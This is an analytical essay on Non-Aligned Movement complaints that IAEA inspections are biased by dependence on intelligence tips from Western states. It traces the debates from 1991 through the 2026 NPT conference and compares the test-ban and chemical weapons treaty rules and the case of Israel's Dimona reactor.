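# Non-Aligned Charges of Bias Against Inspectorates That Rely on Western Intelligence

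## The Non-Aligned Movement, the nuclear inspectorate and the charge of bias

International inspectorates check whether states keep agreements not to build certain weapons. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear activities. Its inspectors can measure what a state has declared, but to find what is hidden they depend partly on tips, in which one government (the informant state) alleges a violation by another (the accused state). Few governments have the satellites, intercepts and agents to supply good tips. The United States, Britain and Israel have supplied many of the important ones, and the states they accused, including Iraq, Iran and Syria, were their adversaries. In 1991 governments fought over whether inspectors could use intelligence at all. Since then, developing states have argued that this dependence makes inspections selective, because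 the inspectorate pursues some suspects but not others in a similar position. They have often made this argument through the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of about 120 mostly developing states. An inspectorate for artificial intelligence, which does not yet exist, would probably face the same argument, since most of its tips would come from one or two powers.

### The Movement and its Vienna Chapter

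NAM grew out of the Cold War. Yugoslavia's president, Josip Broz Tito, took much of the initiative, and the first summit met in Belgrade in September 1961. According to *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, members wanted to avoid becoming "pawns in the struggles between the major powers". The 121 members include India, Indonesia, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. They also include Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, all of which the IAEA's governing board has at some time found in breach of their inspection agreements.

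NAM has no constitution and no permanent secretariat. The chair passes to a new country at each summit, and members decide by consensus, which NTI describes as substantial agreement rather than unanimity. A single objector cannot always block a joint text, but a sizeable minority can usually weaken it.

At the IAEA the Movement speaks through its Vienna Chapter, the members' diplomatic missions in that city. The missions agree on a statement, and the rotating chair reads it out. In September 2012 Iran held the chair, and its ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, delivered NAM's statement on Iran's own case. The statement expressed NAM's "confidence in the professionalism and impartiality of the IAEA Secretariat", according to the Kuwaiti news agency KUNA.

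Most NAM members also belong to the Group of 77, a bloc that developing countries formed in 1964 to bargain over trade and development. Brazil, however, belongs to the Group of 77 but is only an observer in NAM. The two groups have run a joint coordinating committee in New York since 1994. In Vienna, the Group of 77 mostly handles budgets and technical aid, while NAM takes up inspections and cases involving particular countries.

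### The treaty, the Secretariat and the Board

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* summarises their duties. The five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) commit to pursuing disarmament, and the other parties undertake not to acquire nuclear arms.

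Inspection duties are divided in the same way. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it declares all its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it and lets inspectors verify them. "Safeguards" is the Agency's term for this accounting, monitoring and inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation and choose what to open to inspection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and accept inspectors only at particular sites.

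A state may also sign an additional protocol, a type of agreement that dates from 1997. It then reports on more of its nuclear industry and gives inspectors wider access, including to places where it has declared no nuclear material, which tips tend to concern. Governments disagree about whether the protocol is now the norm. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), the European Union called the comprehensive agreement and the protocol together the current standard of verification. The Arab Group and Egypt replied that only the comprehensive agreement is legally required and that the protocol is voluntary.

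Two bodies inside the IAEA handle an allegation, and the charge of bias means something different for each. The Secretariat, the staff under the Director General, investigates and reports. It treats a tip as third-party information, meaning information from neither the accused state nor the IAEA's own inspections. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, votes on whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, which is formally called non-compliance. It can also refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Critics could accuse the staff of being credulous or yielding to pressure. Governors are diplomats who take instructions from their governments, so nobody should expect them to be apolitical.

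### Five charges in one complaint

The word "bias" covers five different charges. They should be considered separately because a state can be right about one and wrong about another, and each has a different remedy.

The plainest charge is that the rules cover some states and not others. At the 2026 conference the Arab Group complained that safeguards were unbalanced between states inside the treaty and states outside it, and pointed to Israel's reactor at Dimona. Kuwait wanted every party to carry out its obligations "without selectivity or double standards", though in the same speech it told Iran to comply with the Board's resolutions. The charge is correct as a description of the law, and would be even if no intelligence agency had ever given the inspectors information. Whether unequal rules also bias the inspectors' work depends on how they choose which states to examine, and this is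 hardest to judge in Israel's case.

Governments that supply intelligence also choose what to disclose. One with good satellites has no duty to report on its friends, and it can withhold what it knows about its enemies until disclosure suits it. Every tip could therefore be true and the overall picture still be lopsided. NAM's 2012 statement on Syria, for example, recalled that Israel's bombing of a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, together with "the late provision of information by some Member States", had hampered the Agency. The charge of selective disclosure arises both when an inspectorate decides whether to admit intelligence and when it picks its targets. Checking a tip against evidence on the ground shows only whether the informant was right about the state it named. Libya, where the intelligence was accepted, contrasts with Iraq and Syria.

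An accused state may also be unable to see the evidence. In the same statement, NAM asked governments holding relevant information, including Israel, to give it to the Agency and let the Agency share it with Syria. NAM was asking for more intelligence, on condition that Syria could respond to it. The long confrontation with Iran over intelligence documents raises the same issue, as do the rules on how much an inspectorate may disclose.

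One charge is that the Board, as the deciding body, votes politically, which is best tested against its voting record. The last charge is that inspection data reach hostile militaries. Inspectors learn where buildings stand and what is in them, and a military could use the same information to choose targets. The relevant evidence is how inspectorates have guarded their files. This charge has had practical consequences since 2025, when Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

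Events in June 2025 connected these last two. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June, and strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities began the next day. In a briefing for the 2026 conference, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026) expected accusations of double standards to follow. The sequence makes the suspicion easy to understand, but it does not establish that governors voted to clear the way for an attack, still less that inspectors' data was used to target the strikes.

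### The April 2025 working paper

The best recent guide to how much of this NAM itself alleges is the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Safeguards* (2025), a four-page paper that the NAM members of the NPT filed on 1 April 2025, ten weeks before the Board's finding against Iran. Parts of it seem to be reused from earlier papers. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that archives conference documents, lists a NAM paper with the same title from 2024, and the newest IAEA resolution cited in the 2025 version dates from 2018.

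The Non-Aligned Movement wants the Agency's reporting to be "factual, professional, technically based" and tied to the relevant provisions of safeguards agreements. It also says, citing Article XII of the IAEA's statute, that "any non-compliance has first to be factually reported by the Agency's inspectors". Together, these demands would stop the Board from condemning a state on another government's word alone. A tip could still start an inquiry, provided that the inspectors then made findings of their own. A report that relied on a foreign document nobody could authenticate would be harder to reconcile with the demands.

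The group also warns the IAEA against "ultra vires" acts, meaning acts beyond its legal powers, and wants a clear distinction between a state's legal obligations and its voluntary measures. It worries that access granted voluntarily will become an obligation. In the same paragraph, the group quotes two passages from the 2018 resolution requiring close consultation with a state over its "State-level approach". The Agency draws up this plan from everything it knows about the country as a whole, instead of facility by facility. That can include information from other governments, so this is the closest the group comes to the subject of intelligence.

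The group's language on confidentiality is firmer. It refers to "undesirable incidents of leaks" and insists that confidential safeguards information should not go "in any way to any party not authorized by the Agency". A companion paper of the same date, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Verification* (2025), says the protection regime needs to be "significantly" strengthened, where *Safeguards* says "further", and calls on all states to avoid putting pressure on the Agency's verification work. Neither paper identifies a leaker or a recipient, and the wording does not rule out transfers that the Agency authorises. Strict secrecy also conflicts with the wish to see the evidence, because once a tip is in the Agency's files, the informant can invoke confidentiality to keep it from the accused.

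*Safeguards* does not use the words "intelligence", "bias" or "selectivity", and the group names no country. Of the five charges, the paper openly makes the one about unequal rules, calling on the nuclear-weapon states and the states outside the treaty to accept full safeguards. It makes the charge about leaking data without naming a military, and only implies the one about political voting. It does not address the informants' choice of targets or the accused state's right to see the evidence. The paper is therefore poor evidence for the claim that some 120 governments jointly object to American or Israeli intelligence, because the position they endorsed is narrower.

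Consensus drafting probably explains part of the silence, since the text has to suit both Iran and the United Arab Emirates. In the statement published by the UAE Mission to the UN (2025), the UAE's delegate aligned the country with NAM and then called the additional protocol indispensable. But the mildness is also long-standing. In September 2003, when the Board was considering a resolution on Iran, the Non-Aligned Movement (2003) objected that the text demanded action beyond the treaty and the additional protocol, and noted that even the protocol did not contain the phrase "unrestricted access". It then declared full confidence in the Director General. For more than twenty years, NAM's joint statements have criticized what governments ask of the inspectors but not the inspectors themselves.

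### The 2026 conference, and what Iran and Russia say

The United States and Israel had attacked Iran twice by the time the NPT's parties met in New York on 27 April 2026, but the Non-Aligned Movement's joint statement was milder than might have been expected. Speaking through Uganda on the opening day, the Non-Aligned Movement (2026) announced nine updated working papers and expressed "full confidence in the impartiality and professionalism of the IAEA". It strongly condemned attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities and rejected attempts by any state to politicise the Agency. It did not mention intelligence supplied by states, and referred only to artificial intelligence, in a paragraph on nuclear command systems.

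A week later Indonesia spoke for the group on safeguards. In the written statement, the Non-Aligned Movement (2026) confirmed that the safeguards paper was among those updated and repeated the 2025 sentence on factual reporting almost word for word, without the word "professional". It left out the warning against ultra vires acts and the complaint about leaks. Indonesia had eight minutes to speak and, according to the UN's automatic transcript, cut the sentence on factual reporting from the spoken version. Judging by the two statements that presented the updated papers, the war had not changed NAM's joint position on how inspectors get or use information.

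The Movement did support Iran in another way. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that NAM nominated Iran for one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidencies, and that the United States objected at length. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, in large part because Washington and Tehran could not agree on a sentence about Iran.

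Iran makes the complaint more harshly when it speaks alone. On 9 September 2026 its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, told the Board that the Secretariat should end its "unprofessional, unobjective, semi-technical, and politically influenced reporting". NAM's joint texts have not used such words about the staff. Najafi called the American-sponsored draft resolution an abuse of process and power. He accused its drafters of quoting the Agency's record selectively and leaving out the Board's decision of December 2015 to close the file on Iran's past work. He also argued that Article XII requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the Agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material. The speech did not mention foreign intelligence either.

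The argument about diversion is weaker than it sounds. The June 2025 finding rested on Iran's failure to answer questions about undeclared material and past activities, and a state can break its agreement that way without anyone proving that it diverted uranium to a weapon. The European Union had also told the conference in May that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost a year, and so could not rule out diversion. Najafi answered that the attacks had made access impossible, but that only addresses who is to blame, and the uranium remains unverified. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), delivered at the same Board session, praised the Agency's "professional, independent and impartial work", which is very close to what NAM had said in April. The Movement's joint text is therefore closer to the EU's position on the Secretariat's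 conduct than to Iran's.

Russia, which is not a NAM member, has taken Iran's side on the Board. In June 2026 it joined Iran and China in a statement opposing that month's resolution as political, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran, China, Russia Reject Western Resolution at IAEA Board Meeting* (2026). After the September vote, a senior Russian diplomat called the new resolution "disgraceful", according to *Russia slams IAEA board's 'disgraceful' resolution against Iran* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Russia risks little by pressing the charge of political voting, but it has less to gain from full safeguards for the nuclear-weapon states, the oldest item on NAM's list, because they would bring inspectors to Russia.

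## Deciding whether inspectors may use national intelligence

For most of its history, the IAEA checked the nuclear material that states declared, and its system was not designed to find what they left out. Iraq exploited that gap in the 1980s by building a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities it opened to inspection. When the programme came to light in 1991, after the Gulf War, governments had to decide whether inspectors should take information from intelligence services.

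### Blix's request and the compromise of 1992

In September 1991 the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its member states, told the Board and the Director General to strengthen safeguards. Hans Blix, then Director General, took his proposals to the Board on 5 December. Maslov and Ustinov (2020) give a detailed account of the debate in *IAEA Verification Activities*. Both are Russian diplomats writing in a personal capacity, but their government wants tighter limits on the use of intelligence, which gives them a reason to stress how much the Board left undecided.

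Blix told the Board that inspectors had found Iraq's undeclared sites because governments told them where to look and the Security Council backed their access. If they had relied on officials in Baghdad, he said, the Agency would have been a "paper tiger". He wanted it to accept information from any source, including the press and national intelligence services. He conceded that governments might have ulterior reasons for supplying information and that it would be a mistake to rely on it unconditionally. But he thought ignoring it would be a bigger mistake, because official information is not always true either.

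Blix proposed a unit of two specialists, reporting directly to him, to receive and analyse the tips and advise him whether to use them. The Agency could then start by asking the accused state for an explanation, which Blix thought would avoid infringing the state's sovereignty. The arrangement would have kept secrets among very few people, and it would also have left three people to decide which accusations the Agency pursued.

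Western governments fully supported the plan. The Group of 77 opposed it, and some delegations feared that the IAEA would become another Interpol, working from the files of national intelligence services. They objected that Blix was lending legitimacy to spying and undermining a system built on sovereignty and non-interference. They added that Iraq's breach was no reason to doubt other states, and that the companies and governments that had sold Iraq its equipment shared the blame. The Soviet delegation, weeks before its country dissolved, agreed that inspectors needed new tools but warned of serious political and technical problems.

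The sovereignty objection was the weaker one, because a tip alone gives an inspector no right to enter anywhere. The point about other states was fair but limited, because a system that checked only declarations could not show that those states were honest. The comparison with Interpol was harder to answer. Blix had offered a procedure for screening tips, but no rule for deciding which were good enough.

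The Board reached a compromise on 25 February 1992. It reaffirmed the Agency's right "to obtain and to have access to additional information and locations". It also decided that inspectors should verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, which gave them a mandate to look for undeclared material. But according to Maslov and Ustinov, the Board did not take up Blix's central request that all member states hand over what they knew about violations by others.

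The Secretariat went ahead anyway, and by May 1993 Blix was reporting that his staff had taken steps to collect and analyse information from member states. The reforms that followed gave inspectors environmental sampling and satellite imagery in 1995 and the additional protocol in 1997, but none of them set rules for receiving or processing a tip. Opposition still faded. In 2010 the parties to the NPT adopted by consensus a final document that called on states to bring concerns about non-compliance to the IAEA. Most NAM members are parties, so they accepted the principle that the Group of 77 had resisted in 1991.

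### The state-level concept

The argument resumed in 2012 over the state-level concept, the policy behind the country-by-country plans that NAM's 2025 paper mentions. As the Carnegie Endowment (2012) explained, the reasoning was that clandestine activity posed the greatest danger, so the Agency should look for clues in every source it had, including commercial satellite images, nuclear trade databases and intelligence from other governments. The Secretariat sometimes called this "information-driven safeguards".

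Under the older system, inspectors applied set criteria to each type of facility, so similar reactors in different countries were likely to be inspected in similar ways. Under the new one, the Secretariat's judgement of a country helps determine how inspectors spend their time there. A tip might therefore affect how intensively they inspect the whole state, where previously it might have led to questions about one building.

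The Agency had also explained itself badly. Hibbs (2012) complained in *Intel Inside* that specialists had been "quietly changing the architecture" of safeguards for a decade without telling the outside world, including member states. In *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, Hibbs (2014) reported that governments were asking which countries the concept would cover, whether the Agency could vet so much data, and whether its deep investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use everywhere. Russia asked most insistently whether information from other governments would make safeguards biased. Its diplomats knew that senior staff who had come from American government laboratories and agencies had guided much of the concept's development.

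After consultations with member states in 2013 and 2014, Director General Yukiya Amano issued a supplementary document, GOV/2014/41, which described for the first time how the Secretariat handles third-party information. In Maslov and Ustinov's summary, such information is only a small part of what the Agency has but can be important, and staff use it carefully and prudently, review it critically and corroborate it against other information. Maslov and Ustinov object that this sets no clear limits. They have a point, because "careful" and "prudent" describe an attitude, and a government could hardly use them to show later that the Secretariat had broken a rule.

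It is also only partly reassuring that tips are a minor part of the files. Hibbs, who defends the system, agrees that the Agency uses information from other states in relatively few cases. Maslov and Ustinov reply that such information lay behind almost all of the Board's findings of non-compliance. They list six states found in breach between 1991 and 2011 but do not go through the evidence for each, so "almost all" is their assertion. Both claims can be true, because routine accounting fills most of the files while a few tips may start the cases that reach the Board.

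### Russia's open-defence rule

In the 2020 version of its proposal, Russia said the Agency should take third-party information into account when planning inspections, and "especially" when drawing conclusions, only if the Secretariat was ready to defend that information in open discussion with member states. Western governments dismissed the idea as micromanagement. In 2018 Christopher Ford, an American assistant secretary of state, accused Russia of trying to undermine the Agency's ability to evaluate all the information available to it.

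Moscow repeated the demand at the 2026 NPT conference. According to *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, the IAEA may rely "in drawing its conclusions" only on information whose credibility the Secretariat will defend in open debate before the Agency's governing bodies. Kondratenkov did not mention planning, so under that wording the Agency could still send inspectors to a site on a secret tip, provided that their conclusion rested on something they could discuss openly. He made no concession on the state-level concept, saying that applying it is "merely an experiment" by the Secretariat and interested states until the Agency's leadership submits a comprehensive report on it to the Board.

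The narrower wording is close to a position that American experts had already accepted. NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), published jointly with a Moscow research centre, came out of two years of meetings between Russian and American specialists. Kondratenkov and Maslov attended some of them as observers. According to the co-chairs' summary, officials may use information from governments to plan their work, but the Agency relies on the findings of its own safeguards activities to draw conclusions. Some participants also wanted the Agency to receive such information under a standard protocol that it could explain to member states. Others worried that plans for individual countries might rest on subjective criteria, and asked for measurable targets to govern how often and how intensively inspectors work in each.

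The open-defence rule would let informant states decide which evidence could support a conclusion, although it is meant to reduce their power. An intelligence service often shares material on condition that the Agency keeps it secret, and the Secretariat cannot openly defend what it has promised not to reveal. The state that supplied the material could therefore allow or prevent its use by lifting or keeping the restriction.

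Russia has also given the Agency information. Hibbs recalls that it told the Agency in the early 1990s about weapons-related work in apartheid South Africa. In 2002 it supplied information that supported the Agency's doubts about the American claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Iraq case is a good argument for letting inspectors receive intelligence, so long as it comes from more than one side.

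### The test-ban and chemical weapons treaties

While the IAEA was working without a written rule on using national intelligence, negotiators in Geneva tried to write one for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which they negotiated between 1994 and 1996. Unlike the IAEA, the treaty would have its own worldwide detection network, with 321 planned stations to detect tremors, underwater sound, pressure waves and airborne radioactivity. Negotiators disagreed over whether a government could also justify an inspection with data from its national technical means, such as satellites and other sensors under its own control.

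Johnson (2009), who followed the talks from Geneva and later interviewed several of the ambassadors, describes the dispute in *Unfinished Business*. The United States wanted to admit any kind of information and pointed to Iraq as evidence that nobody could rely on an international system alone. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national intelligence entirely. Both said they had suffered from false American intelligence, and China called national technical means "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective". The Group of 21, made up of developing and mostly non-aligned states, largely sided with them because it did not want to legitimise a method that only a few privileged states possessed and could abuse. Russia accepted data of the kind the international stations would produce but wanted to exclude intercepted communications and human agents, which it regarded as espionage.

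Several governments looked for a compromise. France would have given national information a different weight from international data, and South Africa wanted the new organisation to evaluate national information objectively. Iran's draft treaty of February 1996 accepted nearly automatic inspections, on paper at least, provided that no foreign intelligence service could trigger them. A request for an inspection could rest only on data from the international network, though the organisation's staff could consider other information as a supplement. If a request met that condition, the first phase would go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, the treaty's governing board, voted to stop it.

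Israel does not fit the usual division between informants and accused. It had said little for most of the talks and generally followed the United States, but on inspections it sided more with China because it feared that hostile neighbours would demand visits to Dimona. It wanted long consultations first and a two-thirds vote, and it thought the staff, rather than individual governments, should have the main right to request an inspection.

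Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the treaty negotiations, broke the deadlock by adding a condition. According to the American government's article-by-article commentary, posted as FAS's *Article IV*, a request may rest on data from the international network, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both, but a state must have obtained the national information consistently with generally recognised principles of international law. Johnson reports that negotiators understood this to exclude espionage. A separate paragraph on national technical means also refers to respect for sovereignty, which states with reservations about those means had requested. According to the American commentary, this reference adds no further constraint. The parties may therefore disagree about what the treaty excludes.

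The United States and China also argued over the voting threshold in the planned 51-member Council. The United States would not go beyond a simple majority of 26, while China wanted two-thirds, or 34. China came down to three-fifths, and the Americans, worried that China would walk away as India had, accepted a threshold of at least 30 votes, halfway between the two opening figures.

A request must include the data it is based on, and the head of the organisation must pass it to the accused state within six hours. That state has 72 hours to explain itself and may speak before the Council but not vote. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. If it finds the request frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay the costs or impose other penalties. These rules are untested because the treaty has not entered into force three decades after states signed it.

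The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments finished negotiating shortly before the test-ban talks began, works the other way round. One state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, and it goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it. Stopping one takes a three-quarter majority, according to *Executive Council*, a page by the OPCW, the organisation that enforces the convention. The Council has 41 members, according to FDD (2021), a Washington research organisation, so the majority needed is 31 votes.

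The difference matters most to governments that would rather not take sides, because abstaining helps prevent an inspection of the accused state under the test-ban treaty but helps one proceed under the chemical convention. Under the test-ban treaty, 22 members can prevent an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead if 11 members don't vote to stop it.

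When governments drafted the chemical rule, countries outside the developing world also feared spying. As Johnson recounts, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections in 1984. It retreated after the Soviet Union accepted, partly because its own defence and intelligence agencies objected, and in July 1991 it proposed a much weaker version. China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously approved. The discoveries in Iraq then moved most governments back towards supporting strong inspection powers, and the United States accepted an Australian and British compromise.

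Under both treaties, a government that wants a suspect site inspected has to make the accusation in its own name. The test-ban treaty gives the right to request an inspection to states, and FDD notes that the chemical organisation and its director-general cannot request such an investigation on their own authority. At the IAEA, by contrast, an informant can pass material to the Secretariat and leave the staff to ask the questions.

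### What better secrecy brings in

Defenders of the IAEA's practice say that informants will not come forward without that cover. The best test of this claim is *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019). It starts from the risk a government takes when it exposes another's cheating. Exposure may bring pressure on the cheat, but may also reveal how the government found out. An agent may die, or the target may change its communications or move its equipment. Their earlier draft chapter in *Secrets in Global Governance* gives the example of Pakistan. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act, but Washington kept the information to itself.

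An inspectorate that can keep secrets can use intelligence without revealing sensitive details. The government provides the information in confidence, technical staff compare it with other sources or send inspectors to look, and the organisation publishes a conclusion that leaves those details out. If the theory is right, governments should share more intelligence, especially about their rivals, once an inspectorate gets better at protecting it, and would-be violators should expect to be caught more often.

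To test this, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and analysed all known proliferation cases, comparing the periods before and after the Agency strengthened its protection of intelligence. They found that stronger protection led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

The result on sharing is more convincing than the result on suspected facilities. Informants would be expected to provide more tips if they were better protected, and the increase is difficult to explain if they did not care about protection. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to credit to confidentiality alone, because the Agency also gained other powers during the 1990s. Carnegie and Carson argue that the end of the Cold War made the reforms possible, but it could also have changed which states wanted nuclear weapons.

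The drawback is that informants still choose what to disclose, which gives them what Carnegie and Carson call "a subtle form of influence". Carnegie and Carson distinguish an organisation's reputation for analysing information fairly from a belief that the information it receives is balanced. The IAEA could deserve a reputation for fair analysis even if governments doubted that its information was balanced. Secrecy also makes the analysis harder to check, because other governments have not seen the evidence and have to trust the staff who have.

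### The disagreement between Acton and Rauf

Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence sharing is critical to effective verification, although it carries risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectorates. He sees the two as complementary. Agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of clandestine work, but inspectorates can go to the site and confirm or disprove the allegation, because other states regard them as legitimate. He wants sharing to become more common and less controversial.

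Tariq Rauf, a former head of the IAEA's office for coordinating verification and security policy, is much less comfortable with the use of national intelligence. In an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, he said that the state-level approach "gradually became politicized" as the Agency came to rely to some extent on intelligence. He said a government would claim that another was buying equipment on the black market, urge the Agency to investigate and forbid it to show the accused state the information. Often the informant also insisted on anonymity. He added that much of the momentum for the approach had come from the United States, including its nuclear weapons laboratories. Rauf was speaking to a Russian institute on whose advisory board he sits, but he also said that under the current Director General governments once again see the Agency as technically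 independent on safeguards.

Rauf goes too far when he claims that the IAEA cannot, "by definition", verify intelligence independently. If inspectors are told that a particular building contains centrifuges and they have access to it, they can go and see. They often cannot verify where a document came from or whether an agent told the truth, which was the difficulty with the documents on Iran's past work. Rauf's practical conclusion is more moderate. He accepts that intelligence may justify asking questions after detailed scrutiny, but holds that the Agency needs additional evidence before it does more.

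Acton, like Rauf, treats a tip as preliminary evidence for a later investigation, so the two nearly agree on how to use a single tip. They differ on whether the practice can grow without damage. Acton's case depends on governments continuing to see inspectors as legitimate, and Rauf thinks that secret accusations from a few states erode that legitimacy. Disputes over tips have kept returning to the Board since 2012, which gives Rauf some support. But many of those disputes concerned states that had also refused access or left questions unanswered, so the use of intelligence was not their only cause.

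### Ban, open use or filter

A ban on using national intelligence would confine inspectors to declarations, their own measurements and public sources. Hardly anyone asks for this now, because of Iraq. An inspectorate that learns only what a state chooses to reveal or leaves in plain sight will miss a competent cheat. A ban also would not end the influence of governments that supply intelligence. They could give their findings to newspapers or publish satellite photographs, which the Agency would then read as open-source information. Governments would mostly do that when publicity suited them, so inspectors would lose many useful tips but still receive the politically motivated ones.

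Open use would let the Secretariat weigh intelligence as evidence in its own right when reaching a conclusion. This helps most when a state refuses entry and inspectors have no evidence of their own. But the Agency would be vouching for material it could not authenticate, and one forgery could discredit its sound findings as well. Requiring it to defend the material in public would give the accused state a better chance to answer, though Carnegie and Carson's results suggest that informants would share less. The test-ban treaty requires the accusing state to identify itself and puts its request for an inspection to a vote, which turns the start of an inspection into a diplomatic contest.

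With a filter, inspectors can use a tip to ask questions and decide where to look, but they must base any conclusion on what they find themselves. Rauf, the Russian and American experts and Kondratenkov's 2026 wording all come close to this position. So does NAM's demand that inspectors report non-compliance factually before the Board acts. Of the three options, the filter gives up the least, since it keeps the leads that exposed Iraq and limits the harm a false one can do. But a state can defeat it by refusing access, which leaves inspectors with an accusation they can neither confirm nor drop. The filter also does nothing about selective disclosure, since it screens only the tips that inspectors receive.

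## Choosing which states to inspect, and the case of Israel

The IAEA may inspect only where a state has agreed to let it in, so it cannot choose freely among the world's nuclear programmes. Critics who call the result selective usually begin with Israel. Most outside experts believe Israel has nuclear weapons, and the IAEA has no right to visit the reactor where they think Israel made the plutonium.

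### Dimona and resolution 487

Israel built the reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help around 1960. Because Israel is outside the NPT, it has only an older, item-specific safeguards agreement, under which inspectors check only listed facilities and material, mainly a small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq. The government neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, but in December 2006 its prime minister made a remark that many governments took as an admission. NAM's leaders condemned the remark at their 2009 summit, and Egypt reminded the IAEA's General Conference of this that September (IAEA, *Record of the Tenth Meeting*, 2009).

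The demand for inspections at Dimona rests partly on a 1981 Security Council resolution. On 7 June that year, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor outside Baghdad that Iraq had placed under IAEA safeguards. Twelve days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 487, which condemned the attack and called on Israel to urgently place its own nuclear facilities under the Agency's safeguards. Israel has not done so in the 45 years since, and governments still cite the request. Qatar has listed it among the legal grounds for acting on Israel's programme, according to Doha News.

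Critics contrast this with the binding demands that the Council later made of Iraq and Iran. The Council gave Israel no deadline and threatened no penalty, and lawyers commonly read "calls upon" as a request. But the circumstances also differed, since the demands on Iraq followed the invasion of Kuwait and those on Iran followed a finding that it had broken its safeguards agreement.

The complaint is sharper because Israel, which keeps inspectors out of Dimona, has itself accused and attacked states that had accepted comprehensive safeguards. It has supplied intelligence about Iran, and it bombed a building in Syria in 2007 and nuclear sites in Iran in 2025.

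### The limits of consent

Israel defends itself on legal grounds. In the 2009 debate its delegate said that the Arab states' draft resolution targeted a country that had broken no treaty, while several of its sponsors had violated their own obligations or were under investigation. Iran's ambassador, Soltanieh, replied that it was hardly surprising that Israel had broken no treaty, since it had not joined the ones in question. He also offered to pay for a fact-finding mission to determine whether Israel's former prime minister or its diplomats were telling the truth about its weapons.

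Both delegates had a point. Inspectors can check only whether a state is meeting obligations it has accepted. Even if the Secretariat had excellent satellite pictures of Dimona, it would have no agreement to compare them with. The Board could find that Israel had broken the terms covering Soreq, but it cannot punish Israel for omitting Dimona from a declaration that Israel never promised to make. The lack of a Dimona investigation is therefore not evidence that the staff are biased.

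NAM itself insists that the Agency keep to a state's legal obligations, which supports this reply. If that rule protects Iran from demands it has not accepted, it also protects Israel. NAM can ask Israel to join the treaty, but it would be inconsistent to ask inspectors to enter Dimona without Israel's agreement.

Critics reply that consent explains the inequality but does not justify it. A government that joins the treaty and cheats risks a finding of non-compliance and referral to the Security Council, a procedure that does not apply to a government that stays out and builds weapons. In its 2021 statement *Application of IAEA safeguards in the Middle East*, the Vienna Chapter of the Non-Aligned Movement noted that Israel was the only state in the region outside the treaty, and argued that "massive imbalances in military capabilities" let one party threaten its neighbours. It also rejected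 Israel's view that safeguards must wait for a regional peace, saying that comprehensive safeguards would help to bring peace about.

In 2009, Cuba accused the United States and others of harassing some Middle Eastern states over alleged breaches while continuing to give Israel nuclear assistance. This complaint was about how governments behave, so the inspectorate could not resolve it by changing its methods.

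### The votes on "Israeli nuclear capabilities"

Arab governments have pressed the issue mainly at the General Conference, where every member has a vote but resolutions are not binding. Their 2009 draft expressed concern about Israel's nuclear capabilities, called on it to join the NPT and place all its facilities under comprehensive safeguards, and urged the Director General to work towards that end. Canada tried to adjourn the debate and lost by 53 votes to 45. Sweden's request for a pause so that European governments could consult then failed on a tie, and the resolution passed. Arab states had sponsored such drafts for nearly twenty years, and Nurja and Crail, in *IAEA Vote to Press Israel Falls Short*, describe this one as the first to succeed.

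Arab governments have not passed a second resolution on Israel. In 2010 the United States and other allies of Israel argued that one would endanger peace talks and a conference planned for 2012 on a Middle Eastern zone free of nuclear weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA assembly votes against resolution to censure Israel*. Common Dreams' *UN Stamps Out Measure to Reign In Nuclear Israel* (2013) describes how frustrated Arab governments tried again after organisers postponed that conference. They lost that vote and the next one, which Fox News covered in *Arab-backed resolution singling out Israel defeated at annual meeting*. The last defeat came after months of Israeli lobbying in dozens of capitals, according to The Algemeiner (2015).

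| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 49 | 45 | 16 | Adopted | IAEA |
| 2010 | 46 | 51 | 23 | Rejected | Nurja and Crail; abstentions from The Jerusalem Post |
| 2013 | 43 | 51 | – | Rejected | Common Dreams |
| 2014 | 45 | 58 | 27 | Rejected | Fox News |
| 2015 | 43 | 61 | – | Rejected | The Algemeiner |

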